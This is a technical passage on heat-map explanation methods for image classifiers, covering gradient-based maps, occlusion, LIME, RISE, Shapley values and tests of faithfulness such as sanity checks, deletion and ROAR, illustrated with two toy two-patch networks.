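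### Why global average pooling removes the error

With global average pooling, every cell of a feature map enters the average equally, so the later layers can't ignore the lower half of the grid. For the networks that CAM was designed for, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

at every cell. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore both equal the CAM map divided by $Z$, and rescaling for display removes that factor. (Grad-CAM also applies ReLU, which its users normally apply to HiResCAM as well.) Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks for which all three methods agree.

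Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also agree if more layers follow the pooling, as in the two-patch example, because those layers receive only the averages, but the map is then no longer an exact division of the score. The feature maps must also be the ones that go into the pooling. In an earlier layer of a ResNet, the gradient generally varies from cell to cell, and averaging it can again highlight the wrong cells.

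Face-recognition networks usually keep the cells separate instead of pooling them, since the position of a nose or an eye matters. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, compared Grad-CAM on such networks with a version that multiplies each cell by its own gradient. The networks had to decide whether a frontal and a profile photograph show the same person. Zhang and Günther removed pixels from one photograph in the heat map's order and measured accuracy as they did so. A lower accuracy indicates a better map, because it means the removed pixels were ones the network needed. For their deepest network, the average accuracy was 74.9% with Grad-CAM's order and 59.3% with the cell-by-cell version's. Averaging the gradient therefore makes a considerable difference in networks that people use, and not only in one with weights set to zero by hand.

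### What enlarging the grid assumes

HiResCAM is blank throughout the dead zone of the modified VGG-16, but also over much of the image that the network can use. Its enlarged map is zero from pixel row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image. Rows 89 to 170 can influence the score through the receptive fields of the top five rows of cells, yet HiResCAM can never highlight them. Rows near 170 probably have little influence, because influence tends to fall off towards the edge of a receptive field. The error comes from enlarging the grid, so it occurs even when every cell has the correct value.

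Draelos and Carin call enlarging the map acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. Neighbouring cells do have neighbouring receptive fields, but it doesn't follow that a cell depends mainly on the pixels beneath it. Draelos and Carin also prove that HiResCAM marks only the locations the network used, but the locations in that proof are cells, not pixels.

Zhang and Günther tested the assumption by tracing individual cells back to the image. They add up the absolute values of all the feature maps at one cell, then alter the image in 500 steps to bring this total towards zero. At each step they compute the gradient of the total with respect to the pixels, divide it by its largest absolute value, and subtract 1/255 of the result from the image. The most sensitive pixel therefore changes by one brightness level and the others by less. Finally, they take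 the absolute difference between the altered image and the original, convert it to grey and blur it. The bright areas show the pixels that had to change to remove the cell's response.

They traced cells of a 7-by-7 grid in ResNet-101 for a photograph of a bear. Some cells depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. They also traced face-recognition networks of different depths on a profile photograph. In the shallowest, IResNet34, each cell in the top row depended on roughly its own part of the image. In IResNet50 and IResNet101, cells in the top row depended mostly on the middle of the face. An enlarged map would place those cells' values along the top edge of the photograph, far from the pixels that produced them.

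Zhang and Günther show traces for a few images but don't measure how far each trace lies from its cell, so we can't tell how common large displacements are or how far they typically move the evidence in a finished heat map. The procedure also finds only one way of silencing a cell, and there may be others that change different pixels. It combines all the feature maps at a cell, including those with no weight in the class score.

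Cells at the edge of the grid should show some displacement. A top-row cell's receptive field extends above the image, so most of the pixels in it lie on the side nearer the middle of the image. This helps reconcile the traces with the centred fields found by Luo and colleagues, who measured the central unit. Enlarging the grid may be a decent approximation near the middle of the image but a poor one near its edges, especially in deep networks. Counting displacements over a few thousand images would settle this fairly easily.

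### FAME on class scores

FAME is also a heat-map method in its own right. Instead of silencing a cell, it lowers the class score by the same small steps and displays the pixels that changed, so it needs no enlargement. Zhang and Günther tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class. For overlap, they marked the pixels above a threshold in each map and computed the intersection-over-union with the labelled object. For removal, they took out the highest-ranked 10%, 30% or 50% of pixels and measured how much the network's performance fell, a kind of test with difficulties of its own. Higher is better in every column:

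| Method | Overlap, threshold 0.3 | Overlap, 0.5 | Overlap, 0.7 | Removal, 10% | Removal, 30% | Removal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.8% | 23.4% | 10.2% | 0.267 | 1.035 | 2.256 |
| HiResCAM | 38.8% | 23.4% | 10.2% | 0.267 | 1.035 | 2.256 |
| Grad-CAM, cell by cell | 40.2% | 24.4% | 10.7% | 0.252 | 0.975 | 2.124 |
| FullGradCAM | 48.8% | 33.1% | 13.1% | 0.253 | 1.020 | 2.289 |
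| FAME | 46.1% | 29.1% | 10.8% | 0.425 | 1.150 | 2.167 |

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM have the same scores, as expected in a network with global average pooling. FullGradCAM, which combines gradients from the input and all the intermediate layers, has the best overlap at every threshold. FAME leads clearly when 10% of the pixels are removed and still leads at 30%, but at 50% it falls behind Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and FullGradCAM.

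One would expect this pattern if a coarse map covers roughly the right region but doesn't show which pixels within it matter most. Half of an image is a large area, so fine detail matters much less there. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the enlargement, because FAME, unlike Grad-CAM, also changes the image repeatedly and blurs its result. FAME is also slower, taking 2,116 seconds on 700 pairs of faces, against 366 for Grad-CAM.

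### What the coarse grid can resolve

On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 14-by-14 grid covers a square 16 pixels wide, and each cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers one 32 pixels wide. The enlarged map has 50,176 pixels, but with a 7-by-7 grid they are all computed from just 49 values. If a single cell of that grid is bright, bilinear interpolation turns it into a smooth blob about 64 pixels across, however small the detail that activated it. The blob's outline comes from the interpolation, not from the shape of the object.

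This resolution is fine enough to separate a cat from a dog beside it, and often an animal's head from its body, but it is often too coarse to show why the network chose one class over a similar one. Selvaraju and colleagues note that their map clearly marks the cat but doesn't show why the network predicted "tiger cat", which could depend on the stripes or the ears. When they used Grad-CAM maps to help train a network to outline objects, the network missed some very thin bicycles, and they suggest that the 14-by-14 grid was the cause.

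Finer grids seem to help with localisation. Zhou and colleagues' version of GoogLeNet, with a 14-by-14 grid, had a localisation error of 43.0%, against 49.3% for the original with its 7-by-7 grid, even though the original classified better. The two networks also differed in their last layers, so grid size may not explain the whole gap. Zhou and colleagues had to remove several late layers to get the finer grid. Earlier feature maps in an unmodified network also have a finer grid, but they respond to simpler patterns and are further from the network's output.

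Selvaraju and colleagues also tried to recover the detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map, which they call Guided Grad-CAM. In a test on photographs with two kinds of object, workers correctly identified which one a Guided Grad-CAM map was for 61% of the time, against 44% for guided backpropagation alone. Grad-CAM determines the region, but the fine lines within it come from guided backpropagation, whose pictures hardly change with the class. A sharp stripe on a cat is therefore weak evidence that the network used the stripe.

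*JAFAR* (2025) instead trains a separate program to enlarge the feature maps before Grad-CAM combines them. It reports sharper and more accurate maps from the 14-by-14 grid of a vision transformer, a network built on attention layers. Sharper edges may follow the object more closely, but testing whether the network relied on the pixels inside them requires changing those pixels and rerunning the network.

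## Heat maps computed by hiding parts of the image

The most direct way to find out whether an output depends on a region is to hide the region and run the network again. This measures the actual change in the output, while a gradient only predicts the effect of a very small change to the input. Suppose the two-patch networks, EITHER (which computes $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$) and BOTH ($\max(x_1 + x_2 - 1, 0)$), receive a left stripe of strength 0.8 and a right stripe of strength 0.6. EITHER outputs 1 with a gradient of (0, 0), yet hiding the left stripe lowers its output by 0.4 and hiding the right one lowers it by 0.2. BOTH outputs 0.4 with a gradient of (1, 1), which predicts falls of 0.8 and 0.6, but hiding either stripe lowers the output by only 0.4, to 0.

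Most of these methods need only the network's outputs, so they also work on a model that people can query but not inspect. But they run the network hundreds or thousands of times per image, while a gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass. The altered images may also be unlike the training images, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the hidden evidence.

### Sliding a square over the image

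Occlusion is the method of Zeiler and Fergus, who slid a grey square over the image and recorded the output at each position. If $f(x)$ is the output for the image and $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with patch $p$ covered, the value of the patch is

$$A_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p}).$$

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". Recording the top class at each position of the cover shows what the network predicts when its main evidence is hidden.

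For an image $W$ pixels wide, a square $w$ wide and a stride of $s$, the network runs about $((W-w)/s + 1)^2$ times. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a 64-pixel square with a stride of 8 on 224-pixel images, which takes 441 runs. A stride of 1 would take 25,921.

Occlusion can miss evidence that occurs twice. With two full stripes, hiding one leaves the output of EITHER unchanged and lowers the output of BOTH by 1, so the maps are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Hiding both stripes lowers each network's output by 1. The blank map for EITHER correctly shows that hiding one patch has no effect, but this doesn't mean the network ignores the stripes. The same can happen in a photograph of two dogs if either dog is enough for the class "dog".

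### Patch size and stride

A square wide enough to cover both stripes lowers EITHER by 1, so the size of the square can decide whether the evidence appears in the map at all. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested this choice on a U-Net, a convolutional network that labels every pixel, trained to find flood water in satellite radar images of 512 by 512 pixels. They hid squares of three sizes, with strides of either the full or half the width of the square. If every square stays inside the image, the number of runs is:

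| Width of square (pixels) | Share of the image | Runs without overlap | Runs with half overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02% | 4,096 | 16,129 |
| 32 | 0.4% | 256 | 961 |
| 128 | 6.25% | 16 | 49 |

The largest squares gave the highest scores because they changed more of the image, but their maps were coarse. A 128-pixel square over a narrow river also covers the land on both banks, and one score can't separate their effects. The 8-pixel squares showed much finer structure, but their scores were lower and they needed 256 times as many runs. Overlapping the squares made the maps less blocky. Schlegel and Hänsch judged by eye that superpixels, irregular regions of similar neighbouring pixels, followed the shapes in the image best.

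We can't get a coarse map by averaging a fine one, because hiding two things together may have an effect that hiding them separately doesn't. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) shows this in maps of an elephant at several patch sizes. It also reports the surprising result that replacing a single pixel changed the prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. That is a reasonable way to choose a readable picture, but it doesn't establish which size best represents what the network used.

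### Hiding random combinations

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, hides several regions at once and fits a simple model to the results:

1. Divide the image into superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random set of superpixels replaced, typically by grey.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

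If $z_i$ is 1 when superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 when it is hidden, the fit chooses the coefficients $a_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z) - a_0 - \sum_i a_i z_i\Big)^2,$$

where $x_z$ is the altered copy and $\pi(z)$ its weight. The heat map paints each superpixel with its coefficient. (LIME usually also restricts the fit to a few superpixels.) Petsiuk and colleagues ran it with 1,000 copies, the setting in its published code, while Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give 5,000.

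With two stripes there are four possible copies. If all four count equally, the fit gives (0.5, 0.5) for both networks. If each hidden patch halves a copy's weight, the fit gives (1/3, 1/3) for EITHER and (2/3, 2/3) for BOTH. The result moves towards that of occlusion as more of the weight goes to copies close to the original. The LIME map therefore depends on the weighting, which readers rarely see.

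RISE does without superpixels and without a fit. Petsiuk and colleagues start with a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability. They enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a 224-by-224 window at a random offset, and multiply the image by this mask, which dims some areas gradually to black. After $N$ masks $M_n$, the value of pixel $i$ is

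$$A_i = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\,M_{n,i},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\mathbb{E}[M_i]$ is the average mask value at that pixel. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Masking every pixel independently would need far more samples, and such speckled masks can also change the output erratically.

Ignoring the masks' soft edges, a pixel's value is the network's average output over all the masks that keep it, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. If masks keep half of the patches, each stripe gets 1 in EITHER, because one visible stripe is enough. In BOTH it gets 0.5, because the other stripe is visible only half of the time. A third, irrelevant patch would get 0.75 in EITHER and 0.25 in BOTH. The stripes therefore exceed the background by 0.25 in both networks, so rescaling the maps for display makes them identical.

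RISE maps can still be useful for finding mistakes. ResNet-50 predicted "cow" for a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep, but the map can't be used to check this.

They also compared RISE with three other methods by removing or restoring pixels in order of their importance on each map. RISE scored best on both networks, followed by LIME, Grad-CAM and the sliding square. But RISE had 4,000 or 8,000 runs, LIME 1,000 and the sliding square 441, so the differences between these three could come from the number of runs as well as the formulas. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) varied the parts of such methods separately. The choice of formula for turning outputs into values, such as LIME's or RISE's, mattered noticeably less than how the image was divided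 and whether the values were assigned to whole segments or smoothly to pixels.

### Shapley values

The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over all orders of switching inputs on, also works for hidden regions. The results are Shapley values, a concept from game theory. If $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the regions in $S$ are visible, the value of region $i$ among $n$ regions is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

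where $N$ is the set of all regions and $|S|$ is the number in $S$. The bracket is the change in the output when region $i$ joins the regions already visible. The fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$ if we reveal the regions in random order. The values add up to the output for the full image minus the output with everything hidden, so they satisfy completeness.

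In EITHER, the stripe that appears first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In BOTH, the first adds nothing and the second raises the output to 1. Each stripe comes first in half of the orders, so each stripe's value is 0.5 in both networks. These averages don't show whether one stripe was enough or the network needed both. The calculation already includes the output with only one stripe visible, which distinguishes the two cases because it is 1 for EITHER and 0 for BOTH.

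Occlusion uses only the Shapley term in which all the other regions are visible, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as a Shapley estimate from a single coalition, and says the estimate is unbiased if the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. Independence can't be sufficient, because occlusion gives each stripe in EITHER a value of 0 while the Shapley value is 0.5, even if the stripes occur independently in the data. The two methods agree if the network adds up the contributions of different regions, which EITHER doesn't do.

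An exact calculation needs the network's output for every subset of regions. With 50 regions, that is $2^{50}$ runs, or about a quadrillion. One approximation samples random orderings of the regions, as *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes. With 64 regions, sampling 100 orderings takes about 6,300 runs.

Another approximation groups the regions into a hierarchy. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) gives an example in which three levels, with 2, 5 and 5 parts, reduce the cost for 50 features to $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ runs. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, split each region into two, and value each half by averaging its effect with the other half visible and with it hidden. A complete tree of depth $d$ takes on the order of $4^d$ runs. They therefore keep splitting only the region with the highest total value until they have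 used up a budget of 100, 500 or 1,000 runs. (A region in which strong evidence for and against the class cancels out could stay unsplit.)

These hierarchical results, known as Owen values, can differ from Shapley values. Suppose any one of three stripes is enough for an output of 1. Their Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the tree first separates the left stripe from the other two, the Owen values are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, though the network treats all three stripes alike.

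The choice of tree therefore matters. The SHAP software builds the usual tree by cutting rectangles in half, while ShapBPT builds its tree by merging neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Rashid and colleagues report that they needed fewer runs to find the object with their tree, and that the 20 people in their user study preferred its maps. But people may well prefer maps that follow the outlines of objects, whether or not the network relies on those outlines.

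### Searching for the smallest mask

Fong and Vedaldi don't average over many masks. They use gradients to learn a single one, with a value $m_i$ from 0 (fully hidden) to 1 (visible) for each pixel. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest hidden area that destroys the class score or probability:

$$\min_m\ \lambda\sum_i (1-m_i) + f_c(x_m),$$

where $x_m$ is the masked image and $\lambda$ is the price of hiding a pixel. The "preservation game" looks instead for the smallest visible area that keeps the output high. Each mask takes 300 iterations, and each iteration needs a backward pass as well as a forward one, so this method does require access to the network's weights.

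The two games together can distinguish the two-patch networks. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5 per patch, deletion has to hide both stripes in EITHER but only one stripe's worth in BOTH. Preservation needs one stripe in EITHER and two in BOTH. A single mask can still mislead, because the preservation mask for EITHER may mark only the left stripe even though the right one would have worked just as well.

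A search using EITHER would also never start from the full image, because EITHER's gradient there is zero. Fong and Vedaldi begin with a circular mask that already lowers the score by 99% as much as blurring the whole image would, which would avoid this problem.

Their early masks often exploited quirks of the network. One contained fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky instead of hiding a pole. To prevent this, they learn a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, enlarge and blur it, penalise abrupt changes, and shift the image by a few random pixels at each iteration. Hiding the marked region is an easy way to check the result. For a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring a box there raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. In their 2019 "extremal perturbations" method, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi fixed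 the area of the mask in advance, which removed the need to choose $\lambda$.

Other methods search without gradients. A greedy search starts with everything hidden and repeatedly reveals the region that raises the score most. Gu and colleagues report that this search takes about 4,080 runs per image with 64 regions. The search can also miss evidence that works only in combination. In BOTH, revealing either stripe first leaves the output at 0, so the score gives no basis for choosing a stripe over an irrelevant patch.

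TRACE tries whole sets of regions of a fixed size, keeps the best ones and samples new sets that resemble them. Starting the greedy search from its result reduced the number of runs to about 3,730 for ResNet-101, on images that the network classified correctly. The average score while revealing regions in order rose from 0.841 to 0.848, but the score for removing regions, where lower is better, worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. Better starting points seem to help only a little here, and only on one of the two measures.

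### What to put in place of the hidden region

A network always receives a complete image, so all these methods need a fill for the hidden pixels, and each kind of fill has its own side effects. A black or grey square adds sharp edges, which Zhang and Günther point out may themselves be features of some class. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example that a network may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. A black fill also hardly changes a region that was already black, which is the same weakness that a black baseline has.

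Blurring avoids the hard edges but may leave information that the network can use. *Hide and Seek* (2026) notes that even a strong blur keeps most of a region's average colour, and Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. *Hide and Seek* also uses a fill that reverses the hue while keeping the brightness and saturation. If this lowers the score, the network depends on colour there, but the score may not change if the network recognises the object by its shape.

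The right fill depends partly on what the pixel values represent. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses wafer maps, which record the state of each chip on a silicon disc. Zero means background in these maps, so filling with zeros removes a defect, whereas blurring the same pixels can leave enough of the defect for the classifier to recognise.

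Schlegel and Hänsch compared five fills on the flood images. They measured how much each hidden square lowered the probability of water in the rest of the area that the network had labelled as water:

| Fill | Typical map |
|---|---|
| Darkest value in the image | Positive scores nearly everywhere, higher on land than on water |
| Average of the land pixels | Water positive in some groups of images and negative in others |
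| Random constant based on the surroundings | Similar to the land average, with more local variation |
| Patch from another image | Similar to the land average, with more contrast |
| The same pixels, shuffled | High scores along the shoreline |

Water is dark in radar images, so filling part of the land with the darkest value adds false evidence of water. In three of the five groups of images, water had mostly positive scores with this fill and negative scores with the land average. The two fills therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the network treated the water as evidence *for* water. Shuffling keeps the brightness values but destroys their arrangement, which explains why its maps mark the boundary. Random noise also added false evidence, because the network labelled noisy regions as water regardless of what had been there.

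The agreement between the three middle rows is weaker support than it seems, because all three methods made nearly the same change. Most of the data set is land, so random values and random patches usually resemble land too.

### Realistic fills and altered training

Inpainting programs replace a hidden region with plausible generated content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that this keeps the altered images close to those the network was trained on. But the heat map then also depends on what the inpainting program tends to generate. *Inpainting Insights* (2026), which uses inpainting within LIME, found that masks made from superpixels often left a thin rim of the object visible. The program used this rim to redraw the rose hips it was supposed to remove. When the mask was widened by a few pixels, the program generated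 background instead, and the classifier's confidence fell significantly.

Widening the mask doesn't help if an inpainting program can still predict the hidden object from the rest of the image. Suppose the program has learnt that stripes come in pairs. When we hide one stripe, the program uses the other to redraw it, so BOTH still outputs 1 and the occlusion map is (0, 0), although BOTH needs both stripes. A low value can therefore mean that the network didn't use the region, or that the program could predict its contents from the surroundings. The prediction difference analysis in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* averages over several plausible fills, so its result depends less on any one of them, but it has the same ambiguity when it samples fills that are likely given the surroundings.

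Another approach keeps the crude fills but gives altered images less weight the further they are from the original data. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) applied this to RISE and improved its score on the ordinary removal test by 14% for ResNet-50 and 7% for VGG-16. On the paper's own modified version of the test, the gains were 25% and 16%.

Researchers can also train the network on images with missing parts, so that a black area is no longer unusual. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) did this with a ResNet-50 and found that its LIME maps differed substantially from those of the ordinary network. Black pixels caused fewer problems for vision transformers, which process an image as separate patches, and leaving the hidden patches out of the input reduced the problems further. Convolutional networks can't leave patches out, because their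 filters need a value at every position. Retraining can make the maps more reliable, but they then describe the retrained network, which is no help to someone who needs to explain a network already in use.

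## Tests of whether a heat map marks what the network uses

Different methods often give different heat maps for the same network and image. Nobody has a list of the pixels the network used, so researchers test the methods indirectly. They randomise the network's weights and see whether the map changes, or they remove the pixels with the highest values in the map and see whether the network's output falls. They also build images where they know in advance what the network has to rely on. Every test misses some faults, and the same map can do well or badly on one test depending on details such as the colour that replaces the removed pixels.

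### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a minimal requirement, that a heat map should change when the network's weights are randomised. Everything a network has learnt is in its weights, so a map that stays the same can't explain what the network learnt. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random values layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and computed a new map after each step. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

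Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test of randomising the network's weights. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight in Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, was random. This fits Nie and colleagues' argument that guided backpropagation mostly recovers the input image. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the attributions. A bird was still recognisable in both methods' maps after several blocks of layers had become random. Adebayo and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between maps from before and after randomisation. It stayed high when they ignored the signs, but when they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency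 maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a rank correlation near zero for Integrated Gradients once the last layer was random.

This happens because multiplying by the input sets the map to zero at every black pixel around a white digit. The maps of two unrelated networks therefore both have the shape of the digit, and differ only in which parts of it are positive. Many people display absolute values, which makes the maps of a trained network and a random one look nearly the same.

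Grad-CAM also passed less clearly than the summary suggests. Measured by SSIM, an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation did. This may be because smooth, coarse blobs tend to look alike.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The gradient maps changed substantially and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented, but guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit in the image. If a map for a CT scan looked the same after training on random diagnoses, a doctor couldn't use it to learn how the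 scan relates to the diagnosis.

Passing these tests shows that a map depends on the weights or the labels, but not that it marks the right pixels. For example, a method that returned the gradient map upside down would pass just as well as the gradient itself.

### What randomisation leaves unchanged

Researchers soon began to use the similarity scores to rank methods, assuming that a bigger change means a better method. Binder, Weber and colleagues argue against this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They noticed that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on an occlusion test. The occlusion test replaced the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies.

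Part of the discrepancy comes from noise. For each pair of patches from maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both patches are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy, which helps them on this test for a reason that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

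The order of randomisation matters too. When only the top layers are random, the layers below still compute the same feature maps, and strong activations usually still dominate the output. Suppose two groups of equal size feed into one unit of a random layer, and the values in one group are five times those in the other. Binder and colleagues proved that when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 6% of the time. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake, no random layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

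Skip connections preserve even more. In a ResNet-34 with one randomised layer near the output, the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones because most of the signal bypassed that layer, so a faithful map shouldn't change much. Randomising layers from the image upwards would avoid the problem with strong activations, since it destroys the feature maps.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but not which of two passing methods is better. That seems right. The occlusion result is weaker as a defence of the methods that failed, however, because a map that ignores the class can still cover the main object and do well. (Five of the six authors also helped to write the 2015 paper that introduced LRP.)

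*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the task affects both the trained network and the images used to compare the maps. If each image contains only a digit, the maps of a trained network and a random one may agree because the digit is the only thing to mark. The paper recommends against testing only on natural tasks of this kind.

### Deletion, insertion and IROF

Randomisation tests change the network, whereas removal tests change the image. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two that have become standard. In deletion, one removes pixels in order of importance, most important first, and records the class probability along the way. If $f_k$ is the probability after $k$ of $n$ steps, the score is the area under the curve,

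$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f_{k-1}+f_k}{2}.$$

In the deletion test, a low score is good because it means that the output fell early. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a high score is good. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted an alternative to boxes drawn by people, which can't show what caused a network's decision.

Deletion and insertion can disagree about a map for good reason. Take an image with a left stripe, a right stripe and a background patch, and recall that EITHER needs one stripe and BOTH needs two. Removing or restoring one patch at a time gives these scores:

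| Order of importance in the map | EITHER, deletion | EITHER, insertion | BOTH, deletion | BOTH, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left stripe, right stripe, background | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Left stripe, background, right stripe | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Background, left stripe, right stripe | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The map in the middle row ranks the right stripe below the background. For EITHER, it gets the best possible insertion score, because one stripe restores the whole output, and the worst possible deletion score, because the output remains until the last patch is removed. For BOTH, it gets the worst possible insertion score and the best possible deletion score. Reporting only one of the two scores could therefore make the same map look perfect or useless.

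The table also shows that the scores depend on both the map and the network. The correct order gets a deletion score of 0.50 on EITHER, the same as the worst order on BOTH. Deletion scores are therefore safe for comparing two maps of one network, but not maps of different networks.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps tend to score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. Insertion starts from an empty image, where a spread-out map restores helpful context along with the main evidence. This may explain why RISE, whose maps are smooth, does especially well on insertion. The paper favours deletion because its early steps stay close to the original photograph, while insertion starts with images very unlike those the network was trained on.

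IROF (iterative removal of features) divides the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, ranks them by their average attribution, and removes them whole in that order. *IROF* (2020) introduced this partly because neighbouring pixels are so similar that removing one of them removes little information. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), which uses about 100 segments per image, explains that a map that picks out a few pixels to which the network is unusually sensitive may do very well on deletion but poorly on IROF, while a map that finds the right regions may do the reverse. A higher IROF score usually means a faster fall in the network's score for the class.

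### Retraining after the removal

In all these tests, as in the occlusion methods, the output may fall because the fill has made the image strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

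Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a heat map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the map. They tested 18 methods on three data sets and trained five networks for each setting.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels or an edge filter, and mostly did worse than random. SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares each noisy map before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the noisy maps. Squaring the three basic maps, without averaging over noise, made them slightly better than random. Squaring makes a large negative value count as important,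 so here too the result depends partly on how one treats the sign.

Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an artificial example of 16 features, only four of which are related to the label. They removed features according to what they call the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 unrelated features first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed the same until they began removing the four related features.

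Another reading of this example is that ROAR correctly identifies which features contain information on the label, while deletion comes closer to identifying which features the original model uses. All 16 features contain the same random noise, in different amounts. If one feature is a signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, a model can subtract the second from the first to recover the signal. A linear model trained on all 16 features will generally do something like this, so it does *use* the unrelated features, and removing them makes its predictions worse. The retrained model doesn't need them because the four informative features are enough to cancel the noise.

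The same gap appears whenever the image has redundant evidence. If a network relies only on the left stripe, a correct map marks the left stripe. ROAR removes that stripe, the retrained network learns to use the right one, and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one and that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant features are gone. They hope to catch such cases by testing several removal rates.

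### A preference for solid blocks

ROAR also favours certain shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs at random, without reference to any network. One removed scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total area:

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
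| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

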